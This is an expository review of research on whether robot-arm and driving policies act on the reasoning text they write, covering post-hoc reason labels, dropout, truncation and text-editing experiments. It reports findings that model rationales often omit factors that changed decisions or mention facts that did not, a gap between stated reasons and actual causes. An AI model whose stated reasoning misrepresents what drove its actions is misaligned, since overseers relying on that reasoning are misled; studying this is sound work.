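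In *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, the Gemini Robotics Team tested how much the planner matters by keeping the action model and replacing the planner with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model. Planning failures rose from 9% to 25.5% of attempts, and total failures roughly doubled, to 44.5%. Action-model failures also rose, from 9% to 13%. This increase may be chance, or the weaker planner may have worded its instructions in ways that were harder for the action model to carry out. Either way, a failure logged as an action failure can be partly caused by the planner.

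Some developers withhold the overall task from the lower-level policy. In *From Code to Action* (2025), this policy receives the current subtask as a line of Python, a record of the robot's progress, the camera images and the state of the arm. It doesn't receive the task description, so it has to rely on the subtask for its instructions. The paper also reports that the policy outputs eight movements at a time, so if the subtask changes partway through, the robot may finish movements that belong to the previous subtask.

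In *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026), the lower policy can bypass the written step because it also receives the user's overall instruction. During training, the steps come from the dataset and presumably fit the overall instruction nearly every time, so the policy has little opportunity to learn which to follow when they conflict. In use, another model generates the steps and will sometimes get one wrong. If the robot still does the right thing, it may have ignored the step and followed the overall instruction.

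Physical Intelligence's later model, π0.5, puts both levels into one network. It predicts a subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and also produces the movements (*π0.5*, 2025). *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that the model predicts the subtask first and updates it less often than the movements. The survey also cautions that reasoning inside a single policy doesn't necessarily create an interface between levels. An engineer can still log the subtask, but can't assume it is the only information that passes from the planning part of the network to the part that produces movements.

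A written step can fully determine the command and still reveal little about how the planner chose it. In *τ0-VLA* (2026), the subtask becomes the lower policy's command at every step. The upper level may accept its first proposal or spend extra computation before issuing the subtask, and a reader who sees only the final line can't tell which happened. *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (2025) describes a planner that looks several steps ahead and scores each candidate subgoal by its probability of success. This score is close to SayCan's second factor. As in the kettle example, the planner may have made its choice because of a number that appears nowhere in the text.

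### Changing what the planner knows

A researcher could test a planner's stated reasons by removing an object, such as a sponge, or telling the planner that the user hates wasting paper, then checking whether the chosen step and the stated reason both change. A literature search found no study that does this systematically with a modular robot planner. This gap is surprising because the planner's input is often plain text that is easy to edit, and the first tests wouldn't need a robot.

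Google Research's demonstration page presents groups of requests that begin alike and end differently, so that visitors can see how the interpretation changes. One group begins with "I spilled my orange soda" and then asks for a replacement, for something to clean up with, or for the robot to throw the soda away. Each request produces a different explanation. The request for something to clean up with leads to "find a sponge". The other two plans both begin with "find an orange soda" and diverge only later, when one robot brings the can to the user and the other goes to the trash. The explanations therefore change with the request, and they differ even between two plans whose first steps are identical. But Google chose these few examples for display, and they vary only the wording of the request, not the kitchen.

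*Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (2026) uses counterfactual questions to test models that plan physical tasks. It scores each answer, largely by comparison with a reference answer, on whether it uses the changed condition, predicts the right outcome and explains how the first leads to the second. The scores measure whether a model can reason about a change, such as a missing sponge, but not whether that change would alter the model's own plan or whether the model would then give it as the reason.

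A study without robots shows what the full test could look like. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) changes the facts of a decision, such as the cost of an option or the severity of a possible harm, then checks both the new choice and the new rationale. The models usually mentioned explicit changes, including the removal of a cost in 97–100% of rationales and an increase in severity in 84–100%. But mentioning a fact didn't mean that it had affected the decision. When the probability of harm rose, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the increase in 92–97% of its rationales but changed its decision in only 30% of cases.

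The study also found the opposite fault. Some factors substantially changed the models' decisions but went unmentioned in their rationales. It notes that a changed number is easier for a model to name than a change buried in prose. A sponge removed from a long description of a kitchen is more like the buried change, so a robot's planner might well react to its absence without mentioning it.

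## How robot policies are trained to write reasoning before they act

A modular planner can use an off-the-shelf language model that can already write plans, but a single policy that writes reasoning and then moves has to learn to write it from examples. Robot recordings contain camera images, an instruction and the movements a person steered the robot through, but no reasoning, so developers add it afterwards.

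### Adding reasons to old recordings

Zawalski and colleagues set the pattern in 2024 with embodied chain-of-thought. They started from BridgeData V2, a public collection of about 60,000 demonstrations in which people remotely controlled a robot arm. Over seven days, a series of existing models labelled more than 2.5 million steps from these recordings:

1. A vision-language model describes the scene in words.
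2. An object detector takes the instruction and the description and draws a labelled box around each object it finds.
3. A short program compares the arm's position with its position four steps later and names the difference, for example "move left" or "close gripper".
4. Two more image models locate the gripper in the picture.
5. Gemini 1.0, a Google language model, receives the instruction, the scene description and the list of movements. It writes a plan, assigns a subtask to each step, and gives a reason for each subtask and movement.

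Zawalski and colleagues then trained OpenVLA on the result. The model learned to output the label text at each step, followed by the seven tokens that encode the demonstrator's movement.

The trace below comes from a trained robot trying to put a mushroom in a cup. The last column shows where the policy's training labels for each line came from.

| Line of the trace | What the policy wrote | Source of the training labels |
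|---|---|---|
| Task | Put the mushroom in the white cup | Gemini |
| Plan | (1) move to the mushroom; (2) pick it up; (3) move to the cup; (4) put the mushroom in the cup | Gemini |
| Why this subtask | The mushroom is picked up, and the cup is the next object to interact with | Gemini |
| Subtask | Move to the cup | Gemini |
| Why this movement | The cup is positioned below the arm | Gemini |
| Movement | Move down | The recorded motion over the next four steps |
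| Gripper | Pixel (111, 61) | Image models |
| Objects | White cup (124, 25, 176, 113); wooden table (13, 21, 241, 248); wooden table again (10, 21, 249, 250) | Object detector |

The trace reads well but lists the table twice and leaves out the mushroom. The person supervising the robot also objected that the cup was in front of the gripper, not below it. In a separate experiment, Zawalski and colleagues fed this and other corrections back to the robot.

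### Reasons that nobody recorded

Gemini wrote the reasons in the training data after the movements had been recorded. It was told that each recording came from "an optimal policy" that completed its task, and was asked "what reasoning justifies that action choice". Its answer had to be consistent with the movements. The movements were actually made by a person, who was never asked the reasons for them.

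Every reason in the training data is a post-hoc explanation, and the policy learns to write such reasons before it moves. Suppose the operator swung the arm left to keep its shadow off a banana that happened to be on the left. Gemini would probably write that the arm moves left because the banana is there. The policy would then learn to write this reason in similar scenes, even though that wasn't why the operator moved the arm.

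Later projects also recorded the actions first and added the reasoning afterwards. In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) used recordings from LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. They gave a vision-language model the movement the robot had just made and asked why the robot should make it.

*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026), a study by researchers at Tsinghua University, Xiaomi Robotics and elsewhere, presents the largest collection so far, with 978,743 recorded trajectories, or about 2,600 hours of robot activity. In one of its sample labels, the written reason doesn't match the movement. The robot has to turn on a stove, and the reason says it "needs to lower its arm" to approach the knob, but the movement label for the same moment is "move left 4 cm, keep gripper open", and the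 path marked in the image runs straight across it. A policy that learned this example perfectly would write about lowering its arm and then move it left. The mismatch probably arises because the researchers write a reason for some frames and reuse it for neighbouring frames in the same subtask, so the lowering may come later.

The movement labels are more reliable because a program computes them from the robot's recorded positions, so if the label is "move left", the arm did move left. But the label only describes the movement and doesn't give a reason for it. It also matches the action by construction, since the label and the action tokens come from the same recording. A policy trained on these examples will tend to produce words and actions that match, whether or not it uses the words to choose the action.

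The trained policy's own reasons could still be faithful, because a reason can explain the policy's action even if it doesn't explain the demonstrator's. If the policy learns to write "the banana is on the left" and then relies on that sentence to move left, the sentence helps explain the movement, even though Gemini made it up. Whether the policy relies on the sentence depends on how it was trained.

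### How the text can reach the movement

A model like OpenVLA computes each new token from all the earlier ones, through a mechanism called attention. In simplified form, the information that goes into an action token is a weighted sum:

Σ *w·v* (image) + Σ *w·v* (instruction) + Σ *w·v* (trace)

Each *v* is the information the model holds at one earlier token, and each *w* is the weight it gives that token. The weights add up to 1, and training shapes how the model sets them. Even a large share of the weight on the reasoning trace doesn't prove that the words matter, because what the model holds at the word "cup" can include information from the image.

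Some newer policies have a separate action component. In ERVLA, the policy the 2026 study introduces, this component reads the internal values the language model computed for the images, the instruction and any reasoning text.

Training doesn't require either kind of policy to use the text. In the notation from the first section, with *r* now the label text and *a* the demonstrator's movement, training reduces

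loss = −log p(*r* | *o*, *g*) − log p(*a* | *o*, *r*, *g*).

The first term falls when the policy reproduces the label text. The second falls when it reproduces the movement, regardless of which inputs it used. If the image and the instruction are enough to predict the movement, the policy can ignore the text without increasing the loss.

A policy should learn to rely on some lines of the trace more than others. Suppose demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half. The image doesn't show which way a given demonstrator will go, but the movement label does, because the program computed it from what happened next. Reading that line therefore helps the policy predict the action during training. The sentence "the cup is positioned below the arm" doesn't help in this way, because the image already shows where the cup is. This suggests that the stated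 movement will often influence the action more than the stated reason does, though only an experiment on a particular policy can confirm it. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* reports that editing the trace of one such policy changes what the robot arm does.

### Why reasoning data improves a policy

Embodied chain-of-thought made robots better at their tasks. With a familiar camera position, Zawalski and colleagues measured a success rate of 66%, against 44% for OpenVLA trained on the same demonstrations without reasoning. A version that wrote only about plans and subtasks reached 48%. One possible explanation is that the robot did better because it reasoned before moving.

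Chen and colleagues, a team that included several of the people behind the original method, tested that conclusion. They considered three hypotheses about why reasoning helps:

- **Better representations.** Learning to write about objects and movements teaches the model to pick out useful features of the image, and these features remain useful when it writes nothing.
- **An easier path through training.** The model first learns simple links, such as the one from "move left" to the matching action, and works up from there to acting on the image alone.
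- **More computation.** Every extra token gives the model more processing before it acts, whatever the token says.

They built training methods that distinguish between these possibilities. To test the first, they trained one policy to write reasoning and then retrained it to output only actions. Another policy learned both tasks at once, but no training example contained both reasoning and an action. A third used *reasoning dropout*, in which the reasoning comes before the action, but a random number of reasoning steps are removed from each training example, sometimes all of them. The trained policy can then output an action without writing any reasoning first.

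To test the second hypothesis, they supplied the reasoning as input during training, again with random omissions, but didn't train the policy to write it. To test the third, they replaced the reasoning with a row of 50 to 350 dots.

The table gives success rates on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks, averaged over the standard version and two harder ones. The last column gives success rates for a real arm on tasks from the Bridge setup, where Chen and colleagues tested only four of the policies.

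| Training method | Writes reasoning in use? | LIBERO-90 | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain VLA | No | 67.4% | 50.5% |
| Full embodied chain-of-thought | Yes | 76.6% | 77.5% |
| Reasoning dropout | No | 76.4% | 60.4% |
| Reasoning first, actions afterwards | No | 72.8% | 69.4% |
| Reasoning supplied as input | No | 70.3% | – |
| Reasoning and actions in separate examples | No | 69.3% | – |
| Rows of dots | Dots only | 63.4–63.9% | – |

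The dots made the policy worse, which is evidence against the extra-computation hypothesis, at least for the small model used in the simulations. Supplying the reasoning as input helped a little. The results most strongly support the better-representations hypothesis. In simulation, full reasoning beat the plain VLA by 9.2 percentage points. The dropout policy beat it by 9.0 points without writing any reasoning, and letting it write reasoning made no difference.

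On the real arm, the policy still performed better when it wrote out its reasoning. Dropout kept about 10 of the 27 points gained, and learning reasoning before actions kept about 19. Chen and colleagues suspect that LIBERO-90 is narrow enough for a policy to memorise the reasoning, whereas the real tasks are more varied. Without the written reasoning, the arm more often grasped the wrong object or hit an obstacle, and its success rate at placing objects on a raised target fell from 58% to 25%.

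The dropout policy on the real arm was the one Zawalski and colleagues had released. Many of its training examples happened to lack reasoning labels, so it had already learned to act without text. Chen and colleagues could therefore run it with the reasoning disabled, which makes the comparison close to deleting the text from a single policy. The drop is good evidence that writing out the reasoning helped the arm, but it doesn't show which lines helped or whether their meaning was responsible. Some traces contained wrong objects or details, and the robot succeeded anyway.

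In one of the weaker methods, the policy learned reasoning and actions from separate examples. Chen and colleagues suspect that it used largely separate parameters for the two. If so, it could describe a scene sensibly and act sensibly in it without one skill drawing on the other, which would be the "beside the text" arrangement inside a single network.

A rise in success after training on reasoning data is not evidence that the written text drives the action. The data may have improved how the policy processes images, and that improvement remains without the text. A policy trained with reasoning dropout does well without text, but that doesn't show that a policy trained to always write text would ignore it.

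*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) reports that text placed before a decision has a strong causal influence on it, and that written reasoning can make stronger VLAs perform worse. A model trained to decide first differs from one trained to reason first in more than the order of its output, so the paper also tests a model that was trained to reason first but made to give its decision before its explanation.

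### Which kinds of text help

In the 2026 study, researchers used the large set of labels to compare the parts of a trace. They trained otherwise identical policies to write different lines before acting, then tested them on VLABench, a set of simulated tasks that includes unfamiliar objects and indirect instructions. Success rates were low throughout. The policy without reasoning succeeded 19.0% of the time, or 25.2% if first trained on the Bridge data. The table shows how many percentage points each line added to or subtracted from the success rate.

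| Text before the action | No Bridge training | With Bridge training | With Bridge training and dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | −1.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Plan | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Current subtask | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Reason for the subtask | −1.0 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| Movement description | +4.1 | +2.0 | +1.9 |
| Future path in the image | +4.8 | +1.4 | +3.0 |
| Gripper position | −0.7 | −5.6 | −0.8 |
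| Object boxes | −1.4 | −6.1 | −1.0 |
| All of these | +8.2 | +2.5 | +4.0 |

Only two kinds of text helped on their own. One describes the coming movement, such as "move left 4 cm", and the other lists the points in the image that the gripper will pass through. Both come directly from the robot's recorded future motion. The line that states a reason was, by itself, slightly worse than no text. Adding it to the movement description raised the gain from 4.1 to 5.2 points, a difference small enough to be noise. A trace may improve a robot mainly through the lines that restate its action, with little contribution from the lines that seem to explain it.

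Gripper positions and object boxes hurt performance most after training on Bridge, where the labels are less reliable than in simulation. A detector may place a box differently in two nearly identical frames, so the policy has to learn inconsistent answers. The researchers call this "CoT contamination" and found that dropout removed most of the harm.

More reasoning data didn't fix the problem for policies that write their text and then output the action as tokens. Training them on four combined sources of data lowered success on VLABench by 2.2 to 3.6 points, depending on the type of task, compared with no such training. The researchers attribute this to mistakes in the text carrying over into the action that follows. If they are right, the text did influence the movement, for the worse. But they inferred this from success rates and did not test it by correcting the text.

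During training, a marker in ERVLA's input indicates whether the model should write reasoning, and in half of the examples it should not. After training, the model normally writes no reasoning, and its action component works from the images and the instruction. ERVLA succeeded on 86.9% of attempts on LIBERO-Plus, which adds changes in camera, lighting, layout and wording to the LIBERO tasks. The same design trained without reasoning labels succeeded on 70.8%. Training with the labels therefore raised the success rate by 16 points, even though the model wrote no reasoning during the test.

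On real robots, ERVLA completed 55% of attempts, against 24% for the original embodied chain-of-thought method, which the researchers describe as slow and brittle. ERVLA beat π0.5, Physical Intelligence's model, by only two points overall. The gap between them was largest on indirect instructions such as "put away the object that is not a fruit", where ERVLA completed 42% and π0.5 completed 31%, but each robot had only 25 attempts at these.

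*Latent Reasoning VLA* (2026) also drops written reasoning when the robot is running and replaces it with internal numerical steps. Speed is a large part of the appeal. In Chen and colleagues' tests on the real arm, the version that wrote out its full reasoning chose about one action per second, even on a data-centre chip, while the versions that wrote nothing chose more than three.

Training with dropout also affects explanation, because it trains the policy to use the bypass. The policy learns to move correctly without text, and may continue to act independently of the text when it is present. If such a robot takes the wrong tin with its reasoning turned off, an operator looking for the reason can turn the reasoning on and repeat the task, but the policy then has an input it lacked the first time. The new trace might contain a useful clue, such as a wrong label on the tin, but it could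 not have caused the original grasp.

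## What happens when a robot arm's reasoning is changed

After training, a robot arm's policy may use its written reasoning or ignore it. To find out which it does, researchers change the text and compare the arm's movements before and after. The easiest change is to cut the text short. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Fast ECoT*, while trying to speed up the embodied chain-of-thought policy of Zawalski and colleagues. On a single graphics card, that policy took about five seconds to write its reasoning and choose one movement. Duan and colleagues cut this to about two seconds by reusing text from the previous step and generating parts of the reasoning in parallel. They then checked whether the faster policy's actions still depended on its text.

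They call their measure *action faithfulness*. A full trace has *N* parts, such as the plan and the current subtask, and after the last one the policy outputs an action *A*. The researchers make the policy act after only the first *i* parts, which gives an action *A*ᵢ, and compute

AFᵢ = ‖*A*ᵢ − *A*‖₁ for *i* = 0, 1, …, *N*.

The right-hand side adds up the absolute differences between the two actions across their seven numbers. If stopping early changes the sideways movement by 0.05 and the downward movement by 0.10 and leaves the other five numbers unchanged, the score is 0.15. Duan and colleagues treat a high score as a sign of faithful reasoning, because it means the action depended on the missing text.

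Over 1,000 steps on LIBERO tasks, the faster policy scored about as high as the original at most points in the trace. Oddly, even with no reasoning at all (*i* = 0), the policy chose an action notably close to its final one. Duan and colleagues suggest that it kept this ability from OpenVLA, the underlying model, which acts without writing out any reasoning.

An unfinished trace could push the action further from its final value than no trace at all. If each part of the trace gave the policy information it needs, the action should instead get closer to that value with every part. The policy had probably been trained to act without text and after a complete trace, but not after a partial one, so cutting the trace short may itself have disturbed the movement.

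A high score therefore shows that the action changes when the text is removed, but not that the policy uses the text's meaning. Even a row of dots could score high if the policy had come to depend on a certain number of tokens before acting. The score is also a distance, so it measures how much the action changes but not in which direction.

The speed tests also suggest that the arm didn't need freshly written reasons for every movement. The faster policy chooses each action using text from the previous step, yet it succeeded in 80.0% of Duan and colleagues' simulated trials, against 70.3% for the original. Much of the old text is still current, though, since only 8.4% of the plan changes from one step to the next.

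### DeepThinkVLA and its makers' tests

Most of the evidence from changing the content of a robot arm's text comes from one policy, DeepThinkVLA. Yin, Lin and colleagues (*DeepThinkVLA*, 2025) built it from π0-FAST, a public VLA that writes no reasoning. DeepThinkVLA first writes a short paragraph that names the relevant objects, gives their positions and ends with the next subtask, for example "Turn the knob on the stove." It then outputs a chunk of ten movements at once and starts again. It computes the movements from the image, the instruction and the text, so it could bypass the text and rely on the image and instruction alone.

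Yin and colleagues trained the policy in two stages. It first learned to imitate 273,465 LIBERO frames to which other models had added reasoning. It then practised in simulation through reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if they earn a reward. In slightly simplified form, the reward was

reward = α₁ × (1 if the task succeeds, otherwise 0) + α₂ × (1 if the text has the right format, otherwise 0),

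where α₁ and α₂ set the weight of each part. Yin and colleagues argue that this stage ties the text to the action, because text and movements that succeed together become more likely together. But no part of the reward depends on whether the text is true or whether the arm did what it describes. A policy that succeeds while ignoring its text earns just as much.

In their own tests, Yin and colleagues first replaced the text with placeholders, and average success on the four LIBERO suites (groups of tasks) fell only from 96.8% to 96.5%. When they replaced it with random content, the average fell to 85.1%. Most of that loss came from one suite, LIBERO-Goal, where success fell from 96.8% to 60.2%. On the other three, it fell by one to six percentage points.

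Yin and colleagues say this happens because the policy follows its text when there is some, and otherwise relies on what it has learned to do from the image. Random text might also do harm because it is strange, but strangeness alone does not explain the much larger loss on LIBERO-Goal, since it should have hurt all four suites about equally.

In a harder test, Yin and colleagues changed the arm's joint limits, so the arm had to reach the same places by different paths.

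| Policy | Text during the test | Normal joints | Changed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | None | 85.5% | 53.9% |
| DeepThinkVLA, imitation only | Its own | 96.8% | 64.8% |
| DeepThinkVLA, imitation only | Placeholders | 96.4% | 60.5% |
| DeepThinkVLA, after reinforcement learning | Its own | 97.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepThinkVLA, after reinforcement learning | Placeholders | 96.5% | 68.8% |

The imitation-only policy lost 32 points, about as many as π0-FAST, and Yin and colleagues call its text "fake reasoning". After reinforcement learning the loss shrank to 24.4 points, and they conclude that this stage made the text matter to the action. The placeholder rows don't support that conclusion. Under the changed limits, removing the text lowered the imitation-only policy's score by 4.3 points and the final policy's by 3.8. The text helped both policies a little, but slightly less after reinforcement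 learning, so the final policy's smaller loss was mostly due to something else.

Yin and colleagues also trained a version without reasoning at any stage. It scored 93.8% on LIBERO, 3.2 points below the full policy. The full policy still scored 96.5% with placeholders in place of its reasoning text, so it kept 2.7 points of its 3.2-point lead without any readable reasoning. Chen and colleagues found much the same in their simulations, where learning to write reasons accounted for almost all of the gain.

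### Setting the instruction against the reasoning

When researchers remove the reasoning text but leave the instruction correct, the policy can still get the goal from the instruction. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, a study from the University of Melbourne, instead makes the reasoning and the instruction disagree. A program replaces each object name in a text with another from a fixed list, so that "turn on the stove" becomes "turn on the cream cheese box". The researchers applied it to the instruction, the reasoning or both.

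*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* ran its main experiment on LIBERO-Goal, whose ten tasks all take place in one scene with the same objects. Because the camera image fits every task equally well, the policy can determine only from words whether to open the drawer or turn on the stove. The table gives the paper's reported results, and each row covers 600 simulated attempts.

| Instruction | Reasoning text | Success at the original task |
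|---|---|---|
| Correct | The policy's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | The policy's own, with object names swapped | 76.5% |
| Object names swapped | The policy's own, written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Object names swapped | The text the policy writes for the correct instruction | 59.3% |

For the last row, the software first gave the policy the current image and the correct instruction, kept the reasoning the policy wrote, and discarded the movements. It then paired that reasoning with the wrong instruction and had the policy act. The reasoning was the only input that contained the right goal, and success rose by 47.8 points, with gains on all ten tasks.

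The experiment is good evidence that the reasoning can determine which task this arm carries out, because this edit could not have helped if the image had already determined the action. The effect varied widely between tasks. The correct text raised success at turning on the stove from 3.3% to 90.0%, but at putting the wine bottle on the rack only from zero to 10.0%.

Before running the last condition, the researchers predicted in writing that restoring the arm's reasoning would bring it within 5 to 15 points of its normal success rate. They believed that the policy uses the reasoning, not the instruction, to determine which object to handle. Restoring the reasoning recovered 47.8 points but left the arm 38.0 points below its normal rate. The researchers had agreed in advance that a gap of this size would refute their hypothesis, and they report that it did. Without the recorded prediction,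 the recovery would have looked like strong support for the hypothesis.

The wrong instruction probably accounts for much of the gap, but perhaps not all of it. Conflicting texts may disrupt a policy trained on instructions paired with matching reasoning. The editing procedure may also have contributed, because it accidentally doubled the markers around the inserted text. When the researchers put the policy's own text back unchanged, at a single moment in one task, the first movement shifted by up to 0.024, compared with 0.092 for the largest component of the original movement. Nguyen and colleagues' equivalent control on driving models gave a difference of exactly zero. The markers carry no information about the goal, so they can't explain why the arm went back to the right task, but they may have made the recovery look larger or smaller than it was.

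The four success rates also suggest that a correct instruction partly makes up for wrong reasoning, and vice versa. A wrong instruction alone lowered the success rate by 38.0 points and wrong reasoning alone lowered it by 20.8, for a total of 58.8. When both were wrong, it fell by 85.8 points. This comparison is only approximate, because the program drew new replacement names for the reasoning in every episode but kept the same wrong instruction for longer.

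The Melbourne researchers looked at five episodes in which the instruction was to turn on the stove but the reasoning named something else. In three of them, the reasoning named a basket, a moka pot or milk, none of which was in the scene, and the arm still turned on the stove. In the other two, the reasoning named the cream cheese, which was in the scene, and the arm reached for it. One of those two traces ended "Turn the knob on the cream cheese." Five episodes are very few, but they suggest that wrong text misleads the arm mainly when it names something in the scene.

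Wrong reasoning did much less harm on the other suites. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* reports that, in earlier runs, swapping the names in the reasoning lowered scores by 19.3 points on LIBERO-Goal, but only 6.2 on LIBERO-Spatial, 4.7 on LIBERO-Long and 3.2 on LIBERO-Object. The design of the tasks may explain the difference. In LIBERO-Spatial, the arm always puts a bowl on a plate, and words only determine which of two identical bowls it moves. In LIBERO-Object, it always puts something in a basket. LIBERO-Long has nine scenes for ten tasks, so the task can nearly always be identified from the scene.

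Other policies may rely on their written reasoning more or less than DeepThinkVLA does. The Melbourne researchers cite an experiment on another arm policy, GraspVLA, that paired each piece of reasoning with an instruction for a different task. GraspVLA carried out the task in the reasoning 94.2% of the time and never the task in the instruction. They also cite Zawalski and colleagues, whose robot's success rate on the hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80% when people corrected its reasoning.

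### More accurate reasoning, same success rate

People who hope to supervise a robot through its reasoning want to correct that reasoning when it is wrong. *When Reasoning Helps Action*, a Stanford study, distinguishes two properties. *Correctability* is whether someone can detect unreliable reasoning and improve it while the policy is writing it. *Actionability* is whether the improvement changes the robot's behaviour in the intended direction. A policy's reasoning can be correctable without being actionable.

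To correct the text, the Stanford researchers built TRUST, a separate model that receives the camera images and the reasoning written so far and estimates the probability that the finished text will be correct. They trained it on about 47,000 pieces of DeepThinkVLA's reasoning, which a vision-language model had marked as right or wrong. When the estimate falls below a threshold, TRUST takes the ten likeliest next tokens and changes the weight of each token *w*:

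new weight = p(*w*) × exp(β × (*g*(*w*) − *ḡ*))

Here p(*w*) is the policy's own probability for the token, *g*(*w*) is TRUST's score for the text with that token added, *ḡ* is the average of the ten scores, and β sets how strongly the scores affect the choice of token. TRUST does not change the policy, which acts on the resulting text.

In the Stanford study, Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, compared DeepThinkVLA's reasoning traces with the images and judged 42.8% of the traces wrong. The proportion may be lower in ordinary use, because the researchers built their dataset from scenes where the policy's own attempts at reasoning contradicted one another. Yin and colleagues had earlier checked 1,000 traces automatically and found that nearly all mentioned suitable objects, positions and actions, but that check covered only the form of the text.

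TRUST raised the share of correct claims about whether the hand was holding something from 69.3% to 90.2%, and about what to do next from 68.8% to 85.9%. Claims about which object was which were already 94.4% correct and did not improve. TRUST therefore corrected the parts of the reasoning that seem most relevant to controlling a hand.

The arm's success rate did not improve. On 1,509 episodes from LIBERO-Plus, *When Reasoning Helps Action* reports 78.86% success with the policy's own reasoning and 78.26% with TRUST. The corrections turned 68 failures into successes but also turned 77 successes into failures. There was room for improvement, since more than a fifth of the episodes failed with the policy's own reasoning.

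The researchers then replaced the text directly, running the same 100 episodes with each kind of text.

| Text the policy acted on | Success |
|---|---|
| Its own | 86% |
| True description and plan | 89% |
| Claims about the grasp reversed | 87% |
| Object names changed | 87% |
| Claims about positions reversed | 88% |
| Stated action reversed | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| No text | 91% |

With 100 episodes, the true effect of each edit could be several points in either direction. Every difference in the table is compatible with zero, so the results don't show that gibberish helps. But an arm that reliably acted on its text could hardly do as well after someone changed "grasp" to "release" throughout.

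The edits altered the arm's movements. The gripper command differed from the original run in 19% to 27% of the edited chunks. However, a true description changed it about as often as no text did (19.1% and 18.6%), and gibberish changed it more often than reversing the stated action. None of the edits detectably changed how closely the hand approached the target object. Some of the differences probably built up on their own, because a changed movement also changes the camera image, and the arm may then close its hand slightly earlier or later.

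### Stated grasps and finger motion

The Stanford researchers also compared the text with the hand's movements. They searched DeepThinkVLA's reasoning for words about grasping or releasing and found a stated intention in 81% of the traces. For each one, they read the distance between the fingers from the simulator, before the text and during the ten movements after it. They counted the intention as followed if the fingers moved more than 2 mm in the stated direction, and as contradicted if they moved that far the other way. *When Reasoning Helps Action* reports that 9.0% of the intentions were followed and 14.9% were contradicted. In the remaining 76.1%, the fingers moved 2 mm or less.

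The 9.0% figure makes the arm seem to follow its text less than it does. *DeepThinkVLA*, an online demonstration page for the policy, describes the gripper command as binary, with +1 for closing and −1 for opening. To keep hold of a tin, the policy keeps sending +1, though the fingers can't close any further. If the text still mentions grasping the tin, the hand is doing what the text describes, but the measure counts this as no motion. It also counts no gripper motion when an open hand is still on its way to grasp the tin, as the text describes, which may take several chunks.

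Suppose an arm takes 120 movements, grouped into 12 chunks, to pick up a tin and drop it in a basket. Its fingers have to close once and open once. Even a policy that stated an intention in every chunk and always acted on it would therefore show matching finger motion in only two of the 12 chunks, or about 17%.

A fairer measure counts only the cases in which the fingers moved, and in those they moved in the stated direction 37.5% of the time. After a stated release, the fingers closed in 23.7% of chunks and opened in 8.7%. One likely reason is that the text was wrong about the scene. In one of the study's examples, the policy generates text describing the arm as holding the moka pot and about to put it on the stove, but its hand is empty. If an arm in that position closed its hand around the pot, it would make the right movement but contradict its text, and the image would be a better predictor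 of its next movement.

With TRUST, matching motion rose from 9.0% to 14.0% and contradictory motion fell from 14.9% to 10.4%. But the fingers moved about as often as before (24.4% of cases, compared with 23.9%), and the success rate didn't change. The corrected text probably just gave a better description of movements the hand was going to make anyway. If so, the text and the actions agreed more often, but the text had no more influence over the hand than before. Comparing the stated intention with the gripper command, instead of the finger width, would at least avoid the problem of the hand already being full.

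### The same correction on a driving model

The results were different when the Stanford researchers applied TRUST to Alpamayo 1.5, one of NVIDIA's driving models. In one scene, the model wrote that it should accelerate because the light was green, but the green light was for traffic going straight, and the car was turning left and faced a yellow arrow. When the researchers inserted text about the arrow and the need to stop, the model planned to slow to a halt. The planned path's average distance from a reference driver's path fell from 8.83 metres to 2.02 metres, using the best of six samples in each case.

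*When Reasoning Helps Action* reports that, across 730 pieces of reasoning, TRUST raised the share judged correct from 75.9% to 90.0%. A second judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, was stricter on a sample of 100 scenes, but the share it judged correct also rose, from 67.8% to 79.5%.

The researchers then had the model drive in simulation through 888 recorded scenes. They looked closely at 300 hard scenes, in which the uncorrected car had at some point been more than 30 metres from the reference path. In these, collisions fell from 15.33% to 10.67% (46 clips to 32). Only the reasoning differed between the two runs, so this is fairly strong evidence that the text affects how Alpamayo 1.5 drives.

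The benefit is less clear across all 888 clips, where the percentages correspond to 144 collisions without TRUST and 136 with it. Since the hard clips had 14 fewer collisions with TRUST, the other 588 must have had six more. That increase may be chance, but the 30% reduction on hard clips doesn't show that TRUST improves safety in general.

The car also stayed closer to the reference path in the hard clips, with its greatest distance from that path falling from 67.33 to 59.56 metres on average. Some of this gain would probably have appeared without any correction, because the researchers picked clips where the car had strayed badly on one run, and a second run would tend to go better by chance. A simpler method, which used TRUST only to choose the best of four finished pieces of reasoning, reduced the distance almost as much, to 61.67 metres. It also raised the share of correct reasoning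 by ten points but left collisions on the hard clips at 15.33%.

To show that the car acts on what it writes, the Stanford researchers counted its statements about braking and measured its speed afterwards. On the hard clips, TRUST raised the number of these statements from 2,701 to 6,066, and the "total speed change" after them went from −8.4 to −24.0 metres per second. The researchers don't state what this total covers. If it covers all the statements, the average slowdown was about 0.003 metres per second, which is negligible. If it was summed within each clip and then averaged over the 300 clips, the average slowdown after each statement was about 0.9 metres per second without TRUST and 1.2 with it, which is plausible.

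On either reading, the slowdown per statement grew by only about 27%. The total grew mostly because there were more than twice as many statements, and it may include the same slowdown twice when statements are close together. The total is therefore poor evidence that the car follows its text, and the collision figures are better evidence.

Those figures don't show whether the corrected reasons helped because they were right or because they mentioned braking much more often and so made the car more cautious. Testing a version of TRUST that added statements about braking regardless of the scene would help to separate the two explanations.

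### Two studies of one robot arm

The Melbourne and Stanford researchers tested the same robot-arm policy and reached nearly opposite conclusions. In one study, restoring the correct reasoning text recovered more than half of the lost success. In the other, it hardly mattered whether the text was true, false or missing.

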